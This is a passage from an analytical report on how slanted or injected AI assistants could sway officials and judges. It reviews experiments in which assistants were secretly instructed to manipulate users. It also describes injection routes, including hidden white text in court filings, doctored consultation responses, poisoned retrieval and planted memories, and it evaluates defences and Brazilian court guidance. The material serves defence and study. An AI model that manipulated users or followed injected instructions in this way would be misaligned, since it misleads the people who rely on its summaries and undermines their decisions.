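Gemini changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied by subject and country. The comparison group read information cards that were also slanted, so the experiments measured how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does. This helps show whether a slanted assistant would sway a decision-maker more than a lobbyist's briefing paper would.

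### Writing with a slanted assistant

Officials also use assistants to draft text, and the suggestions can influence them even if they never ask for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested the next few words whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

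People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in its favour, and an assistant critical of it had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. This effect is small, about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically differ).

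Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts, but probably not all of it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The assistant's slant showed most in posts that people finished in under 160 seconds, but was still clear in posts that took four to six minutes. A stronger design would have included a balanced assistant, because some of the difference might come from receiving suggestions at all, whatever their slant.

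A follow-up tested more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty and votes for people with felony convictions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't see any.

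This last result matters for people who draft with an assistant and rewrite everything it suggests. A clerk who deletes every suggested sentence has still read them all, and may write their own sentences in response. Checking the finished draft for AI-written text would not reveal this influence.

### Noticing the slant

A person who notices the slant can in principle allow for it. The experiments give very different figures for how many people do.

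| Experiment | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | disagreeing that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable | 10% if the slant matched their own view, 30% if it didn't |
| Sabour and colleagues | mentioning signs of a hidden motive without a prompt | 13–29% in financial scenarios, 8–10% in emotional ones |
| Fisher and colleagues | answering that the model was probably or definitely biased | 54% |
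| Salvi and colleagues | reporting bias or promotion | 22%, or 15% when the assistant hid it |

Much of this variation probably comes from how the studies asked about bias. Fisher and colleagues asked about it directly, and because their experiment was political, participants would know what sort of bias to look for and might answer yes on a hunch. Sabour and colleagues left people to bring it up themselves. Advisers in an office aren't asked whether a summary seemed biased, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

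The figures from Jakesch and colleagues also show that people were worst at noticing a slant they agreed with. A third party who wants to turn a minister's mild preference into a firm decision would therefore face less scrutiny than one who wants to reverse that preference.

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who recognised the bias were less affected by it, although they warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The follow-up on writing assistants tested warnings before and after the task, and its senior author, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped."

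Commercial labels did little better. In the book experiment, 55.5% of people who saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error also allows for a reduction of about 12 points, so the result doesn't prove that labels are useless. The two groups also took part in separate studies, about two weeks apart.

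### An interface that exposes the tactics

A much more detailed warning did work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an assistant for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The assistant secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take large risks.

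Everyone talked to the same manipulative assistant, but about half saw disclosures from an added interface called DISARM. After the assistant's third reply, the interface showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that contained a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and stated the hidden motive it might serve.

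Participants rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved towards the belief the assistant was promoting by an average of 15.3 points without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

Smith and colleagues tested the whole interface at once, so they can't say which part made the difference. One plausible explanation is that a "Sponsored" label leaves users to work out how the sponsorship affected the advice, whereas DISARM points to the sentence and states the motive. A less encouraging explanation is that people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may report little change of mind because any other answer would look foolish. The disclosures affected people's intention to act on the advice less than their view of how ethical the assistant was.

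The main obstacle to using DISARM in a ministry is that the interface only displayed the tactic and motive the assistant had written down before each reply, and a real attacker would not supply these. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

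A less accurate detector would also put warnings on honest advice. The experiment had no honest assistant, so it can't show how much good advice people would reject because of those warnings. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research that found disclosure can backfire, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

Counting manipulative tactics may be the wrong approach. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 conversations between people and assistants trying to steer them, found that the tactics existing methods identify don't correlate with how far beliefs move. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Tagging flattery would also miss a summary that leaves out the tackle shop's figures.

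### Whether it helps to know the user

An attacker who has taken over an account can read its history, and an operator may know a great deal about each user. Researchers still disagree about whether this knowledge makes an assistant more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues describe two conflicting findings. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation had only small effects, and that the amount of factual content the model provided mattered much more. The conflict may come partly from differences in how the two teams defined and carried out personalisation.

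The newer experiments don't settle whether personalization makes manipulation more effective. In the book study, people were somewhat more likely to choose a sponsored book if the assistant had related it to their tastes, but underselling the other books was more strongly associated with their choosing it. Sabour and colleagues gave every version of their assistant the participant's personality traits, so they had no version without them for comparison. The manipulative assistant in the DISARM study had no such profile and still moved people by 15 points.

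An attacker would probably gain more from a minister's diary than from a personality profile. The evidence that psychological tailoring, which uses traits such as anxiety or agreeableness, adds much is mixed. An assistant that knows the minister has to decide on the fishing season by Thursday, and worries about jobs in one coastal town, can pick the facts that bear on the decision. Simulated users responded strongly to that kind of relevance, which is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about factual content. An honest assistant would use the same facts, so this kind of steering is hard to forbid.

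### Expertise, accountability and a second source

A judge or senior official has different training from a paid volunteer, has to answer for the decision, and can usually consult other people. Each of these differences could weaken automation bias, but only under certain conditions.

Knowing about AI offers at best slight protection. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of AI as above average were less affected in some comparisons, but the differences were mostly weak, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways too. According to a commentary in The Transmitter, expertise in the technology would not have protected the people in the follow-up on writing assistants. The conference trap for peer reviewers supports that view because it caught many machine-learning researchers. However, the trap used a harmless phrase, and they might have read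 a false criticism more carefully.

Knowledge of the subject should help more, but these experiments mostly excluded it. Fisher and colleagues chose obscure topics for a separate test of opinions, and Smith and colleagues steered people towards questions they were unsure about. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes medical-themed experiments in which people classified tissue images with advice from a biased AI system. The researchers invented the images and the clinical setting so that prior knowledge could not affect the results. This cleanly tests whether people follow biased advice, but it leaves out the prior knowledge that might protect a doctor.

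Subject knowledge would protect against some forms of steering more than others. A fisheries specialist would probably question a claim that fish stocks had tripled in a year, but could miss an omission as easily as anyone else.

The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* notes that people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may turn to human advice instead, even when the AI is usually more accurate. A judge who once caught an assistant inventing a case may therefore be warier of it for years, but someone who changes only the emphasis of a summary gives the judge no such error to catch.

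Having to answer for a decision gives people a reason to check, but they still have to know what to look for. A participant who picks a novel doesn't have to defend the choice to anyone. But the reviewers in the conference trap risked having their own papers rejected, and the two American judges who withdrew faulty orders in 2025 answer to higher courts. In both cases some people took the risk anyway, or didn't know that a staff member had taken it for them. These are only the cases that went wrong, so we can't tell from them how many other people were more careful because they were accountable.

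Accountability could also make matters worse. An official who expects criticism may want a defensible paper trail more than a correct answer, and a fluent summary with references looks defensible. Rules that require a person to review an assistant's output could encourage this if nobody checks what the review involved.

A second source is the most promising of the three, provided the person uses it. In the scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, participants had read descriptions containing the facts they needed to reject the harmful options. For instance, one product went over the user's stated budget, and another had few or no reviews. Many people switched to a harmful option anyway. In the book study, the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the high success rate applies to people with no independent information.

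A person's own first judgement can serve as a second source. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. It is reassuring that they usually kept their first answer, but the same rate of change would be worrying in a judge's rulings.

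Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This is sensible, but the participants who played mayor had also set out a budget first, and their budgets still moved by several points. An adviser who hasn't read the consultation responses has no first judgement to write down. They could form one by reading two or three of the responses before opening the summary, though that takes time the assistant was meant to save.

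Asking a colleague helps only if the colleague has read the originals or relied on a different source.

### From paid volunteers to a minister

Senior decision-makers would probably be less affected than the volunteers in these experiments. Ministers have party commitments, long memories and opponents who will point out what a summary left out. Judges hear both sides. Most of the volunteers faced a choice they had never thought about and would soon forget, and some researchers deliberately picked questions on which people were easy to sway. Smith and colleagues, for example, used the eight statements that had produced the largest shifts in an earlier study.

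The assistants, which were instructed to persuade, also had unusual freedom to answer doubts and change approach over several turns. Text hidden in a consultation response might affect only one paragraph of one summary. The experiments on writing assistants, which made brief suggestions and did not respond to objections, may be closer to that situation, and the first of them found a shift of only about 0.2 standard deviations.

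A shift that small can still matter when a decision is close. Suppose officials' leanings on a plan follow a bell curve, and a slanted assistant moves all of them 0.2 standard deviations toward approval. Support would rise from 50% to 58% if officials were evenly split, but only from 2% to about 3% if almost all of them opposed the plan. An attacker would choose a decision on which the minister could go either way, so average effects among volunteers are little guide to the effect in that case.

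Several other differences suggest that the effects on officials could be larger. Participants in the book study had no chance to build trust in their assistant, while an official may have used one every day for a year and found it accurate. Haste made people's posts more slanted in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, and few volunteers have as little time as a judge with thousands of open cases. Three of the experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. A sponsor who could choose which book to promote to each person would also probably do better than one whose books were picked at random.

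Akbulut and colleagues found changes in behaviour even when participants could commit money, so real stakes don't remove the effect altogether. But much less depends on a volunteer's small sum than on a contract or a prison sentence. Most of these experiments also measured beliefs or choices within minutes of the conversation, so they don't show whether the effect would last until a minister makes a decision.

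On balance, these results apply better to the adviser in the fishing example than to the minister. The adviser works alone and in a hurry on unfamiliar material, with no strong view of it, much like someone choosing from a catalogue of books they haven't read. A well-slanted summary would very likely affect the note the adviser then writes. Its effect on the minister is much less certain, and none of these experiments measured the effect on a second reader. The minister never talks to the assistant and may have reasons to ignore the note, but may also trust it more than a machine's summary because a colleague wrote it.

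## Tests of technical defences

People seldom notice when an assistant is slanted, and most warnings have helped them little, so it would be better to stop the slant before it reaches them. Developers can make prompt injection harder in several ways, and the best current models resist nearly every attack in some tests. But those tests mostly check whether an outsider can make an assistant leak data or take an action its user didn't want, and few check whether an outsider can make it write a misleading summary.

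### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking for OpenAI's models, which puts the system message first, then the developer, the user, and the output of tools such as web search. Each training exercise in the paper starts with a simple rule from a trusted source, such as an order to reply in a certain data format. An attacking model then writes a message from a less trusted source, tries it on the model in training, and revises it. A short program checks whether the reply obeys the rule, and the training rewards the model if it does.

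After this training, GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted all the attacks in a fixed internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%. People who could keep revising their attacks, and earned a bonus for succeeding, still beat the trained model on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original. Their success rate against the trained model fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked its replies. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation.

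The fixed set tested for harmful actions, such as sending malicious emails. The human testers had to make the model break a rule that a program could check, and no short program can check whether a summary is fair.

The ranking rule itself also leaves room for steering. Guo and colleagues define it as a process of elimination. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that comply with the i-th source, counting down from the most trusted. Then

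Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies are in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Under this rule, the model follows instructions from a less trusted source unless they conflict with instructions from a more trusted one. In the fishing example, the adviser has asked for a summary of five responses. An instruction in the fifth response to put the supporters first doesn't conflict with that request, so a model that applied the rule literally would follow it. A real model may have learned to follow such instructions less readily. The adviser could also create a conflict by asking the model to treat all the responses equally.

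Ranking by source works even less well if the software pastes the responses into the same message as the request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that current methods give everything in one type of message the same authority. They tested whether models could follow finer rankings, of up to 12 levels, written into the text itself. No model passed half of the 853 tasks, but a single mistake was enough to fail a task. In one half of the test, tasks had an average of about 13 requirements, and a model that met each of them 93% of the time would meet all 13 only 39% of the time. However, nobody was trying to trick the models, which might have lowered their scores further.

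Training against injection can also make a model less likely to report an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with a version that had extra training to resist injections. They gave both models about 4,300 emails containing injected instructions and asked them to summarise each email and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email the attackers wanted, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the one with extra training flagged only 54.6%. Both would get a perfect score on a test that counted only unauthorised actions, yet the adviser would be much better off with the ordinary model, which would usually reveal that a respondent had tried to influence the summary.

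### Marking and screening outside text

In data marking, a simpler measure, the software puts tags or other marks around outside text and tells the model that nothing inside them is an instruction. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes that Microsoft found such marks made successful injection harder. But in experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of a passage could influence the model more than its label did. Marking also does not protect against false evidence, such as invented sales figures.

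Guo and colleagues tested a related measure, repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. This made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After the model's extra training, add-ons of this kind reduced its capability more and improved its robustness less, and some made it easier to attack.

A detector is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. David C warns against detectors that look for known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's detector, Prompt Guard, on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which was a false claim of authority in one email (for example, that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply) and an ordinary request in the other.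 The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This test was slightly unfair, since Meta built Prompt Guard to spot commands. A real company might also have given its assistant that permission, so even a person could not have judged the email from its text alone. Any detector used against steering has the same problem. One that reads the fifth response, for example, cannot check how many fish are in the river. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recognising a well-made attack to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

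Hidden text is easier to detect because software can find it without judging whether it is true. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) proposes several checks that journal editors can use against hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Software can compare the text extracted from the file with the text that image recognition reads from the page. White lettering appears only in the extracted text. The software can also make small changes to the submitted paper and test whether the AI's verdict becomes unstable.

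Unlike most defences, these checks target slanted judgement. Comparing the file with the visible page could expose the white text in the court filings. It could also expose the hidden skills in job applications, which detectors that look for commands mostly missed. It can't catch a misleading paragraph that is visible to everyone.

### Keeping outside text away from the controls

Some developers assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what can happen next. The best-known design of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), which builds on a split between two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose the adviser asks an assistant to summarise the five responses and email the summary to the minister's office. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

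1. A planning model, which sees the request but none of the responses, writes a short program. The program opens the five files, has them summarised, and emails the result to the minister's office.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the responses and writes the summary.
3. The program stores the summary with a label recording where its contents came from. The planning model never sees it.
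4. Before the email goes out, ordinary software checks the labels against rules about who may receive what.

Text hidden in the fifth response can't add a recipient or open another file, because the planning model fixed those steps before any model had read the response. But the text can still change the summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limitation of CaMeL and similar designs. In its example, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't make the assistant do anything else, but it can change the content of the email in any way.

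This is because the adviser knows in advance which actions they want but not what an honest summary will say, which is why they need one. Software can therefore check the recipient against a list, but it has nothing to check the summary against.

Dishonest content can even affect an agent's actions if the plan depends on that content. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The agents' plans included routine branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appeared. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent could then follow its plan to a malicious website. A ministry's agent might have the plan "if most respondents object, draft an alternative", and anyone who changed the count of objections would then control whether it drafted one.

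Foerster and colleagues considered two extra checks. One compares the screen with the page's underlying code, and the other uses a second model to confirm the first model's reading of the screen. They designed an attack to exploit the weaknesses of each check.

These designs also make assistants less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs. Foerster and colleagues' agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on computer tasks. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also criticise CaMeL for not inspecting the agent's final answer to its user. They suggest scanning it for suspicious links, repeated injected commands and contradictions with the task. Such a scan could stop a summary from passing on a malicious order, but it would probably not detect that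 the tackle shop's figures were missing.

*ORBIT* (2026) describes another version of the two-model design, in which the planning model receives a cleaned-up summary of the outside text instead of the text itself. This protects the planning model's tools. However, the adviser relies on the summary itself, and the model that writes it is exposed to the doctored response.

Mathematical proofs have the same gap. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan but never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the twin couldn't also be made to leak. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it reads outside text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only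 one tool call.

An assistant that summarises the fishing responses and can't send anything would easily pass a test for leaks, but it could still describe the objections as "concerns about the transition". Dongol's proofs concern leaks, and the paper sets aside attacks that misdirect an agent without leaking anything.

### Reading each document separately

The most promising design against slanted summaries limits how much any one document can affect. For a tool that screens job applications, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each résumé to a separate copy of the model, which can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. A dishonest applicant can still inflate their own form, as they could by simply lying on their résumé, but they can't alter anyone else's.

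A consultation tool could do the same, with a form that records each respondent's position, main reason and any figures. In the fishing example, the software would count three responses against the plan and two in favour. The doctored response comes from a supporter, so its hidden text couldn't improve the count. It also couldn't shorten the tackle shop's entry, because the model that processed the shop's response would not have received the hidden text.

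The drawback is that somebody has to design the form before reading the responses. If it has no space for figures, the tackle shop's figures are lost even without an attack. An adviser who then asks a model to turn the forms into prose also has to keep free text out of them, because a free-text answer could contain a hidden instruction.

The same approach works for some questions that an assistant answers from retrieved passages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite a method by Xiang and colleagues (2024) that combines separate answers so as to tolerate tampering with a few inputs. In the simplest version, the model answers from each passage separately and the software takes a vote.

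Suppose the adviser asks in which month the fishing season now closes, and the search returns ten passages. The answer is September in the eight unaltered passages and October in the two altered ones. If the model reads all ten together, an instruction in one altered passage could make it disregard the rest. If it answers from each passage separately and the most common answer is used, September wins by eight votes to two, whatever the altered passages contain.

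More generally, let c be the number of honest passages that give the correct answer, w the number that give the most common wrong answer, and k the number of altered passages. The correct answer is sure to win if

c > w + k

Here that is 8 > 0 + 2. If the honest passages all agree, the vote can survive four altered passages out of ten. Five altered passages produce a tie, and six let October win by six votes to four.

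Voting therefore fails where retrieval is already weakest, on questions with few independent sources. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, planted passages could fill all five places in the search results. A search about a minor port may return three relevant pages, two of them from the same interested party. Voting also counts ten copies of one article as ten independent sources. Limiting each publisher to one vote would help if the software could identify who owned each site, which is hard with a network like Pravda.

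Voting also requires answers that the software can match. If the adviser asks what a shorter season would do to the town, eight unaltered passages might give eight different answers, from lost trade to recovering fish stocks, while the two altered ones agree word for word and win with two votes. The software could instead keep only the points that several passages make, but it would then discard honest evidence from a single source, such as the figures for lost trade, which only the tackle shop gave.

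### Tracing sources and controlling memory

Source tracing shows the user which passages a statement came from. An easy way to do this is to ask the model to cite them. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) relies less on the model's own account. It removes parts of the context and measures how this affects the answer.

In one of the few analyses to consider slanted advice directly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss tracing for an assistant that summarises product reviews. They warn that citations may show why the assistant recommended one product but not why it passed over another, so an attacker who disparages a rival product could go unnoticed. Attackers can also study what gets cited and write reviews to match. Users also have to read the citations, and perhaps count them, because one complaint may come from a single review and another from hundreds.

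Tracing in the opposite direction might help the adviser more. The software could list the responses or paragraphs that had no effect on the summary, which would include the tackle shop's figures. The software could also rewrite the summary without the fifth response. Removing one respondent should not greatly change how the summary describes the other four, so a large change would be a good reason to open the file. Neither check proves tampering, since models leave things out by accident and their wording varies between runs.

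Memory needs a similar record of origins. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites recent work that ties the authority of each stored memory to its source. With such a system, a note planted by email would keep an email's low authority, even months later. The adviser could then see that the preference for brief objections came from a web link and delete that preference.

Dongol's work shows why a defence has to cover memory as well as tools. Withdrawing tools, including those that read further material, stops an injected program whose changes disappear afterwards, but not one that can overwrite stored information that the agent's own plan later sends out. This result is about leaks, and there is much less evidence on how well memory controls prevent slanted advice.

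### The newest results

In 2025, attackers got past twelve recently published defences, including data marking, by adapting their methods to each one. Developers have since trained newer models against automated attackers, which can be far more effective than people. OpenAI found that its automated tester beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

The latest models do much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes one technique that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests.

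| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks, typed by the user | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, through tools and outside content | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser tests, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser tests, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

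The rows come from different tests, so the table can't show which company's model is safer. The companies also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, while Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings against an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour.

Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people in a public challenge made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all the attempts failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about one in 2,000 with 95% confidence, but they probably weren't, since people tend to try similar ideas. Willison also warns that a more sophisticated attacker could still get through.

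The assistant in that challenge had instructions not to let anything in an email lead it to reveal secrets, change its own files, run commands or send data out. It had no rule about describing emails fairly to its owner, and nobody tried to make it give an unfair description.

Developers know that slanted advice is a risk. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that recommends a worse apartment because of text in a listing. But OpenAI says its automated attacker for browser agents searches for ways to trigger actions such as emails and bank transactions. A safeguard in ChatGPT checks for information about to be sent to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks it. This safeguard would not detect a slanted apartment recommendation, because no information is sent to a third party.

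One of Anthropic's system cards tests prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing, and covers political even-handedness in a separate chapter. Both parts could miss a document that makes an otherwise fair model write an unfair summary. Dziemian and colleagues' competition came closest to testing this with its hidden contract deadline, but the attack also had to make the agent mark the email as read.

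These results are good evidence that current models rarely obey a stranger's order to do something harmful. They probably also mean that crude orders to slant a summary would mostly fail. They show little about whether models would follow a polite request that fits the task, and almost nothing about whether false evidence would mislead them.

### Whether design can contain the problem

In a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C concluded that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He advises organisations to rely more on fixed limits on what the system can do, to keep detailed logs, and to distrust any product marketed as stopping the problem. He suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for that job.

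The Decoder reports that OpenAI also doubts it can guarantee security but is optimistic about finding attacks and fixing them quickly. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds, which the company caps because some customers will lie. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, but argue that an agent built for one job can.

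David C largely agrees, recommending the same kind of design and citing their paper. Both sides expect some attacks to fool the model and want to limit the damage. This approach is convincing for refunds, payments and private files, where a company can set a limit in advance. A summary has no obvious equivalent of a refund cap, because a single misleading sentence may be enough to influence a decision.

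David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, shouldn't be able to do anything the stranger couldn't. Applied to trust, the rule would mean that the adviser should believe a summary no more than the least reliable response that went into it. Hardly anyone uses a summary that way, but the adviser could partly follow the rule by using the summary to choose which responses to read first and taking anything that goes into the minister's note from the responses themselves.

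## What courts, governments and companies have put in place

Institutions that use AI assistants try to control the assistants' inputs and how people use the outputs. Brazil's courts have published unusually detailed plans for this, probably because they have had so many cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales and in the United States relies mostly on a person checking the AI's work.

### Brazil's national guidance

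On 9 June 2026, four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) unanimously approved guidance to the courts it oversees about hidden instructions. *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, 2026) proposes measures but does not order courts to adopt them, and it leaves open whether the CNJ will issue binding rules later.

The CNJ distinguishes two dangers. An assistant might leak something, such as a password or a sealed document. Or someone might manipulate it into distorting a summary, leaving out an argument or favouring one side, which is steering. The CNJ recommends handling a filing roughly like this:

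1. Software extracts the text of the filing, including attachments and any words in images, and treats all of it as untrusted data. It labels each passage with its document and page.
2. The software also records how the text looks, such as its size, colour and contrast, and uses this to separate what a person would normally see from hidden or odd text.
3. The visible text goes to the model. The software holds back the rest, but keeps it, logs the reason and lets a person inspect it.
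4. The model answers in a fixed format. A summary has fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and anything uncertain, preferably with a reference to the supporting page.
5. A filter outside the model checks the answer for things it should never contain, such as passwords, personal data or, in a tool meant only for summaries, wording that reads like a ruling.
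6. If the system finds a hidden instruction, the court records this in the case file, where both sides can see it.

Recording how the text looks improves on some earlier advice. *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário* (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de Rondônia, 2025), issued by Rondônia's state court in November 2025, six months before the Parauapebas ruling, requires among other things that documents be converted to plain text before an AI reads them. This removes any instructions in a file's properties. But white lettering can survive the conversion, and because plain text has no colour, the model would receive the hidden words in the same form as the visible ones. The court also requires two sensible checks that don't depend on the file format. Staff must test each system with doctored documents before launch and inspect a random sample of its output afterwards.

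The CNJ's fixed format makes some omissions easier to notice, because an empty field stands out. It gives less protection than the design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a separate copy of the model reads each document. Under the CNJ's plan, one model may still read the whole case file, so text in one side's petition could affect what the model writes about the other side. A misleading paragraph in ordinary black type would also reach the model with the rest of the visible text.

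The CNJ wants courts to keep records after an incident, including the original document, the versions of the model and system prompt, the settings, and the full input and output. Staff could use these to repeat the request several times, with and without the hidden text, and see whether the summary changed. That would show whether the text had affected the assistant, which the court cases left open, but not whether the judge had relied on the summary.

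The CNJ proposes using Sinapses, its national register of court AI, to decide which systems need attention first. The register would record whether each system reads outside documents, uses retrieval and separates suspicious text, and which attack tests it has been through. Auditors would test both the model and the software that prepares the documents. The CNJ warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security, and recommends repeated tests with varied attacks that adapt to the defences.

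### What the council concedes

The CNJ acknowledges that output filters are necessary but not sufficient. They work when someone can define the forbidden content in advance. A filter can stop a summarising tool from writing "I grant the request", but it can't detect a summary that looks impartial but gives only the weaker of the defendant's two arguments.

The guidance also acknowledges that human review can become a formality, especially in courts with heavy caseloads. Reviewers need to see which passage each statement came from, which text the software held back and where the model was uncertain. In the ruling that approved the guidance, *Nota Técnica* (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, 2026), council member Rodrigo Badaró likewise argues that saying the decision remains human isn't enough, because judges and staff need the technical means to spot and isolate an attempt at manipulation.

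In Brazil, a March 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice (CNJ) already prohibits courts from using systems whose results people can't review, or that leave users completely dependent on the result (quoted in *Nota Técnica 24/2026*, Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, 2026). But a system can comply even if its users are too busy to check the results.

The CNJ divides its measures into three levels so that courts can adopt them gradually. The initial level includes human supervision, logs and basic output controls. Courts separate hidden text and link statements to evidence only at the next level, and run attack tests only at the last. A court that stops at the initial level would therefore depend on human review without most of what the CNJ says makes it effective.

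The CNJ has a reasonable case for going slowly, because it expects that demanding everything at once would strain budgets and lead courts to comply only on paper. It gives priority to systems that use language models to process documents from outsiders, so the courts most exposed to steering should reach the later levels first. But the guidance sets no deadlines for reaching those levels.

The Superior Court of Justice's technology committee took note of the CNJ's recommendations on 12 August, but the minutes, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, 2026), record no decision to adopt any of them. The court was already using its AI computers to analyse hidden instructions, and had run 32 training classes on Logos, its drafting system, in May and June.

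### Minas Gerais and the Fifth Region

The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG), which advises the state's judges, had more confidence in human review than the CNJ. In *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (CIJMG, 2026), dated 5 May, it argues that staff neutralise any injection that got past the filters if they critically read and validate everything the AI writes. The CNJ's view, a month later, is more convincing, because close reading can reveal a strange order or an unsupported claim, but a reader who hasn't seen the case file can't notice what the draft leaves out.

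CIJMG also recommends that judges use AI assistants only to summarise, extract information or search, not to weigh evidence or decide who should win. This limit would probably have defeated the São Paulo petition's hidden instructions to rule on fees and urgent relief. It would be less effective against the instructions in the Ibirité appeal, which were only to produce a slanted summary.

CIJMG supplies a protective prompt for judges to give the assistant along with their request. It instructs the assistant to take orders only from the user and to report any hidden instruction, who filed it and whether the assistant obeyed it. If it finds one, the assistant must also draft a section of the ruling that imposes the maximum fine on the party, refers the lawyer to the bar and refers the party's conduct to prosecutors.

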